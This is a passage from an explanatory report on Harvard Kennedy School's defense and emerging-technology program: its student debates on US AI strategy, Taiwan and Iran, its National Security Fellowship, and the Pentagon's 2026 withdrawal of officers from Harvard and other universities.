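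Much depends on how large the American lead is and what the country could do with it. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, Jake Sullivan estimated the lead over China at about six months and warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A lead that short strengthens the first team's case against delay, because a slow legislature could use up all of it. But it also makes a decisive advantage less likely, because China might have the same capability before the US military learned to use its own.

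The students also disagreed about whether AI companies should be able to limit how the military uses their products. One side said that the United States already has a chain of command under civilian control, in which commanders and their lawyers apply the rules on the use of force. They argued that letting a company block some uses would give its executives a veto over military operations, which the makers of rifles and artillery don't have.

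The other side replied that AI in war mostly automates tasks people already perform, and that the military should treat it as a weapon where it works as one. Nobody controls a bullet after firing it, they argued, but the law governs the decisions that lead up to the shot. They concluded that the military itself should build legal limits into AI systems, through its purchasing requirements or by controlling the systems directly.

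Both comparisons have problems. A rifle maker has no further say once it delivers the rifle, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers has to keep providing it. A soldier chooses a target before firing a bullet, while an autonomous weapon may select one long after a commander activates it. A lawyer can review the commander's general instructions in advance, but not the weapon's choice of target.

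The two sides were closer than they may have sounded, because neither wanted companies to decide what the law of armed conflict requires. They disagreed about whether commanders only need to apply the law when they use an AI system, or whether the military must also build it into the system's design. The second view seems stronger for weapons that select their own targets, since a commander may have no chance to intervene later.

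Critics of the strategy said it gave directions without enough authority to enforce them. They made an exception for the Department of War's memorandum, which names the officials responsible for each action, creates a "Barrier Removal Board" and sets up seven priority projects. The Action Plan has much less force. Participants thought Congress would have to write the proposed national standard into law and fund it, and that the strategy would need bipartisan support to survive a change of president.

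The debate ended without consensus on whether the strategy was sufficient. In his account, Workman concludes that acceleration can succeed only if the government's capacity to manage AI grows with it, which is close to the opposing team's position. He does not report a vote or say who argued for which side.

The organizers assigned the teams, so students may have had to defend views they did not hold. This is good training for government work, because officials often have to explain a policy they argued against or predict an opponent's objections. But the debate did not teach students to make decisions, because nobody had to recommend a change to the strategy, say what it would cost or respond when it went wrong. Holding the debate in private may have made students more candid, particularly any who expected to work for the government, but it also means that outsiders have to rely on a short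 summary by one of the organizers.

### Taiwan and Iran

In the companion debate on Taiwan, which the Center reported a week earlier, students took up the more familiar question of whether the United States should publicly commit to fighting if China tried to take the island by force. Under its policy of "strategic ambiguity," the United States does not say whether it would fight.

The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* reports that supporters of a commitment said ambiguity weakens deterrence because it makes backing down easier. Opponents feared that a promise would provoke China, leave fewer ways out of a crisis and reduce Taiwan's incentive to pay for its own defense. A promise would also require exact definitions, and a blockade or cyberattack might kill many people without meeting the published conditions for an American response. One compromise was to promise a military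 response to an invasion but stay vague about blockades and lesser pressure. The account's main conclusion, that either policy needs careful execution, sounds a lot like something Rosenbach would say.

In a third session, in April 2026, the organizers ruled out compromises. Students had to argue either that the United States should declare victory in Iran and wind down its military operation, or that it should expand its attacks. A ceasefire had been announced only eight days earlier. Both teams agreed that the war had to end in negotiations, but one wanted more military pressure first and the other thought waiting would waste American leverage.

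The Belfer Center's *Debating America's Next Steps in Iran* calls the session both a wargame and a debate. It seems to have been mostly a debate, since the published account describes no moves by an Iranian team and no new events for the students to handle. National Security Fellows moderated all three sessions. Colonel Jay Ireland, who moderated the Iran session, was the officer in Sanger's Taiwan scenario the next day.

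### Learning from guests

DETS also brings in senior officials to talk with students. One was Admiral Christopher Grady, then the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Diletta Milana, a master's student, wrote on the Belfer Center's DETS page that the AI discussion included liquid neural networks. These networks can adjust how they respond as the incoming data change, which could be useful for a drone flying through unfamiliar surroundings. Grady stressed that both people and technology had to be ready for what was coming.

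A session like this lets students ask how a senior commander thinks about AI, which they could not easily learn from a published strategy. But Milana's short account mentions no disagreement and no particular weapon or military operation. Serving officials also have to defend government policy, and students may hesitate to challenge an admiral.

Other guests have discussed the civilian side of the same problems. In February 2024, Stephanie Nguyen, then chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, spoke about regulating AI companies without making American firms less competitive. Student teams argued over much the same conflict two years later. Jen Easterly, then head of the federal cybersecurity agency, discussed protecting the coming election and said her agency's strategy was to amplify the voices of state and local election officials, whom Rosenbach's project had trained in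 2018.

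## How did serving officers learn and teach there, and why did the Pentagon withdraw?

The officers who moderated the 2026 debates on AI strategy, Taiwan and Iran were National Security Fellows, and among the last officers the Pentagon sent to Harvard. Graham Allison, a former dean of the Kennedy School, and the historian Ernest May founded the fellowship in 1984, almost forty years before DETS existed, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard leaders salute National Security Fellows* (2026).

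### A year in Cambridge

According to the Belfer Center's *National Security Fellowship*, the armed services and federal agencies nominated fellows through their own internal procedures, so officers could not apply directly. The fellowship year counted as senior service college. The Center describes it as ten months long, though its 2024–25 dates, August 1 to June 30, span eleven.

The aim was to help officers move from "operational to strategic expertise." A lieutenant colonel who has commanded a squadron knows how to carry out an operation, but a general may have to advise on whether to begin one, defend its cost to Congress and explain it to allies. Fellows therefore studied public management as well as security, and met politicians, journalists and diplomats.

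After a week of orientation, the fellows enrolled in classes at the Kennedy School, Harvard's business and law schools, Harvard College, MIT, and the Fletcher School at Tufts University. They could join working groups in eleven Belfer programs, and they helped with DETS events and publications. The Center lists no required courses, so what fellows learned about AI must have depended heavily on their own choices. One officer could take a computer science class at MIT and work with DETS on autonomous systems, while another could spend the year on the Arctic and nuclear weapons.

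By April 2026, the fellowship had more than 800 alumni, including General Chance Saltzman, who went on to lead the US Space Force. Their success is weak evidence that the teaching was good, because the services nominated people who were already likely to be promoted.

Harvard's other students also learned from the fellows. At a farewell reception that month, Meghan O'Sullivan said that more than half of the Kennedy School's students come from abroad and that many of them had never imagined befriending an American officer. She said that graduates regularly name their conversations with service members among the most powerful moments of their time at the school. A future foreign minister could well remember a year of classes with an American colonel, so her account is plausible, though people tend to be generous at farewells.

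### What the officers taught

The fellows did some of the teaching in a weekly seminar series called "For the Common Defense," each choosing a topic from their own professional experience. The Belfer Center's *For the Common Defense Study Group* describes the eight sessions of fall 2023, the first semester after DETS took over the fellowship. More than 100 Kennedy School students and fellows attended, though it is unclear whether that was the usual audience or the total for the semester.

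The war in Ukraine dominated the series. Lieutenant Colonels Andrew Rhodes and Michelle Sabala discussed US defense in Europe before and after the invasion, including a partnership between California's National Guard and Ukraine's military that dates from 1993. Erin Crosby covered intelligence sharing. Lieutenant Colonel Brent Peterson, a pilot, examined why Russia's plan for a quick victory failed and how airpower can prevent a stalemate. Colonel Casey Wilson, an Army medical planner, spoke about the health of Ukrainian refugees.

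Alliances were the other main theme. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Perrottet explained how regional groups within NATO might help contain Russia, and Jason Baldock, a group captain in the Australian air force, gave his country's view of the Indo-Pacific. Julina Hooks covered competition with China, including "grey zone" tactics, which are hostile acts that stop short of war.

None of the eight sessions was about AI. Rochelle Hicks came closest to the technological side of DETS's work with a seminar on how hostile actors exploit global supply chains. She explained the signs that a supplier has been compromised and how to respond, which is practical knowledge for anyone who buys chips or software for an army.

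For spring 2024, the fellows planned ten more seminars, on subjects including autonomous weapons, emerging technologies, space policy, disinformation and Defense Department modernization. It is not clear which took place. The series certainly continued, since the Belfer Center's *For the Common Defense* counts 54 items, but that total does not show whether the session on autonomous weapons took place. That session would have been valuable because lawyers can explain the rules for approving a strike, and an officer who has worked under those rules can add how long approval takes and where it tends to go wrong.

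Belfer's separate International Security Program did hold a seminar on a proposal for military AI. According to the Belfer Center's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) the F-47*, research fellow Steven Christopher would argue for removing the pilot from the Air Force's next fighter. He estimated that this would save about $1.25 billion a year and expected the aircraft to be stealthier and more maneuverable, with a longer range and more room for weapons. These gains are plausible because a cockpit takes up space and the human body limits how sharply a plane can turn.

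Christopher promised to answer six objections. Three were about whether people could trust the AI, whether it could handle unexpected situations, and whether using it would be legal. The others were about quantum computing, communications, and high-power microwaves, which can disable electronics. The announcement includes neither his answers nor the calculation behind his savings estimate. Still, he made a specific proposal with a price, which gives an audience more to debate than a general talk on emerging technology would.

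### The two memorandums

On February 6, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would end graduate-level professional military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard. The order, in the Department of War's *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026), applied to active-duty service members starting with the 2026–27 school year, but those already enrolled could finish. Hegseth also told the services to review their graduate programs at the rest of the Ivy League and other universities with similar faults.

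Three weeks later he extended the cuts. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) canceled 93 senior service college fellowships at 22 institutions. Harvard lost 21, the most of any institution. A Johns Hopkins program for space scholars lost 11, Saint Louis University 8 and MIT 7. The list also included seven Washington think tanks, among them the Brookings Institution. This second memorandum applied to all of the department's personnel, including civilians.

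Harvard's 21 places outnumbered the dozen officers who held National Security Fellowships that year. Hegseth gave no breakdown, but other Belfer programs hosted officers too. Lieutenant Colonel Kira Coffey, for example, was a National Defense Fellow in the International Security Program, according to the Belfer Center's review of 2025. The decision probably affected much more than DETS.

The Pentagon's cuts did not affect most military education at civilian universities. The American Council on Education (ACE), which represents colleges, reviewed internal Pentagon guidance from February and reported in *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) that the cuts did not apply to officer training for undergraduates, tuition assistance for off-duty study, or some professional degrees in medicine, dentistry and law.

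### Hegseth's reasons

Hegseth mainly complained that Harvard changed officers for the worse. He said in the Department of War's *War Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University* that too many had come back with "heads full of globalist and radical ideologies." In his first memorandum, he wrote that the faculty was partisan, viewed military action negatively and discouraged other opinions, so that officers learned "what to think not how to think."

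He also criticized the university as a whole. He said campus research programs had worked with the Chinese Communist Party. He accused Harvard's leaders of encouraging an environment that celebrated Hamas and allowed attacks on Jews, and of still promoting racial discrimination that the Supreme Court had ruled illegal.

Hegseth also doubted that expensive civilian universities gave the military as much for its money as public universities or its own master's programs. In the second memorandum, he added that senior officers should study strategy and joint operations, taught with "realism" and grounded in the country's founding documents.

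The order came during a wider fight between the Trump administration and Harvard. Settlement talks had collapsed on February 3, and President Trump had said he would demand $1 billion from the university, according to Duke Law's *Defense Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University*. The timing makes it hard to rule out that Hegseth meant to pressure Harvard, though he did not present his decision that way.

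The argument about cost should be the easiest to check, since the Pentagon knows what it paid and what became of the officers, but ACE found that the department had released no analysis from its review. The criteria for replacement universities are also a little awkward for Hegseth's case. He wanted places with "intellectual freedom" and few public statements opposing his department, but a university that really has intellectual freedom cannot guarantee that such statements will be few.

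The evidence from DETS on political bias is mixed. Rosenbach and Kathleen Hicks, its best-known senior fellow, held their highest posts under Democratic presidents, so an officer could reasonably have found the program's leadership one-sided. But O'Sullivan, who runs the Belfer Center, worked in George W. Bush's White House. In the debates that the fellows moderated, one team defended the Trump administration's AI strategy and another argued for expanding the attacks on Iran. These examples don't show whether Harvard's classrooms in general are politically biased.

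### The critics' replies

Some critics found the order insulting to officers. A former Marine officer, registered Republican and Kennedy School graduate argued in Just Security's *Hegseth’s Intellectual Purge is an Insult to His Officer Corps* that people trusted with lethal force and national secrets can survive a seminar. He pointed out that Hegseth earned a master's degree at the Kennedy School in 2013 and left as conservative as he arrived. Hegseth had already answered this in 2022, when he said that he "may have survived it" but that many other students had not. The fact that two graduates kept their opinions doesn't show that other students did, but the Pentagon has not offered any better evidence that they didn't.

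Others thought the officers influenced the universities more than the universities influenced them. At Princeton, which lost one fellowship, Shapiro said the officers had given students a richer understanding of the military's views and sacrifices, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’*.

Branch and Cameron (2026) make the argument most relevant to DETS in *The Hegseth Doctrine*. They write that civilian research universities are central to progress in AI, cyber and space, and that officers who study there learn to judge a new technology by dealing directly with its developers instead of having to rely on briefing slides. The contacts remain useful when the officers later manage large weapons programs. J.B. Branch works on AI policy, and Allan Cameron is a retired Air Force major who oversaw nuclear and space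 purchases. Both are Kennedy School graduates.

They do not think war colleges can fill the gap, because most students there are senior officers with similar careers. They quote Rosenbach, who said that officers "need exposure to nontraditional military perspectives and thoughts." They add that China is bringing its universities and armed forces closer together, and cite a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Universities were among the top recipients.

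Much of this evidence is about research, which the two memorandums did not stop. For example, Branch and Cameron mention an Air Force contract worth up to $1.5 billion for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, but the Pentagon can keep funding that work without sending officers to study there. They also warn that the policy could affect more than 230,000 service members. That figure is hard to reconcile with the guidance ACE saw, which leaves tuition assistance, by far the larger program, unchanged.

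Their argument is strongest for universities where officers would have been close to military AI research. Carnegie Mellon, which houses the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, lost five fellowships, according to Ma's Fortune article *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* (2026). An MIT representative told the student newspaper, The Tech (2026), that the institute's programs in computer science and other fields were "critical to modern defense." The argument is weaker for Harvard, where the fellowship was a year of policy study and technical classes were optional. Officers there mainly lost the company of civilians and foreigners who would later hold power, and the option of taking a class at MIT.

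How much expertise the military loses also depends on where it sends officers next. The University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, both on Hegseth's list of 21 possible partners, have plenty of engineers. Some others, such as Hillsdale College, could offer much less on AI.

### Who could still come?

The dozen fellows then at Harvard finished their year, but applicants to the Kennedy School's degree programs were unsure of their status. In November 2025, about 8% of the school's degree students had a US military affiliation, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Military to Sever Some Academic Ties with Harvard, Hegseth Says*. That figure includes veterans, whom the order did not cover, so the share the order could affect was smaller.

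Reports differed on whether officers could attend at their own expense. Military.com's *Why the Pentagon Is Cutting Off Harvard and What That Means* (2026) interpreted the policy as ending only the Pentagon's sponsorship. A month later, the same site's *Harvard Kennedy School Prepares Contingency Plans After Pentagon Restricts Military Participation* (2026) warned that commanders might refuse permission even to an officer with a full scholarship. Asked to explain, a Pentagon spokesperson had "nothing to add" to Hegseth's video, according to WBUR's *Harvard Kennedy School offers contingency plans to military students*.

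On March 4, Dean Jeremy Weinstein wrote to active-duty applicants with two offers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Kennedy School Offers Contingency Plans for U.S. Military Applicants*. Those admitted could defer for up to four years instead of the usual maximum of one, long enough to get past the end of Trump's term. Or they could ask for a quick decision from one of four other policy schools, at Chicago, Michigan, Tufts and the University of Texas at Austin. Tufts was an uncertain option because Hegseth had just canceled six fellowships there. Michigan was safer because it was a possible Pentagon partner. It is not known how many applicants accepted either offer.

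The National Security Fellowship almost certainly had no 2026–27 class. Speakers at the April reception called the change a hiatus and looked forward to the program's return, but they expected no new fellows in the fall. The Belfer Center's September announcement of more than fifty new fellows and scholars described experts on diplomacy, economics and nuclear policy and did not mention an incoming group of officers. The fellowship could have continued with civilians from intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, or with officers from allied countries, but there is no sign that it did.

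### The American Service Fellowship

The Kennedy School did gain a new group with military experience that fall through the American Service Fellowship, which gives 50 people $100,000 each toward a one-year master's degree in public administration. The school reserves half the places for veterans, reservists and active-duty members. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Kennedy School Unveils American Service Fellowship* reported the launch in July 2025, seven months before Hegseth's order, so the fellowship was not a response to it.

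The new fellowship is a poor substitute for the old one as a way of educating the military. It is aimed at people below the senior ranks, according to *Helping vets, other public servants take next step in leadership* (Pazzanese, 2026), and several fellows had already left the service. Shannon Jackson, a fellow who spent 28 years in the Navy, wants to work on economic development in San Antonio. National Security Fellows would have taken what they learned about AI back to a command or the Pentagon, whereas Jackson and her classmates will mostly take it into civilian life, where experience of war may be rarer and more useful.

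Gannon Hendrick, a fellow and lieutenant colonel, retired from the Army Reserve before enrolling because nobody had made clear whether Hegseth's order applied to reservists or to people paying their own way. He told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs*, 2026) that he did not want the Army to accuse him of a violation six months into the course. The first memorandum covers only active-duty members, so he may not have needed to retire.

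### Executive programs and the replacements

Thousands of officers and civilian defense officials have attended the Kennedy School's executive courses since the early 2000s. Some of these courses, particularly Rosenbach's program for generals and ministers, very likely lost American officers after February. But the Pentagon never said whether a one-week course counts as a "certificate program," and no attendance figures since the order appear to be public. Foreign officers and retired American officers can still attend.

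Nobody seems to have challenged the decision in court. Duke Law recorded no litigation in the months after the announcement, and the Crimson's October article mentions no lawsuit or change of policy. By then the Pentagon had begun to replace the canceled fellowships. In August it chose the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Virginia Tech to host education for senior officers, according to The College Fix's *Department of War taps Virginia Tech, UNC Chapel Hill* (2026). Both had been on Hegseth's list of possible partners since February.
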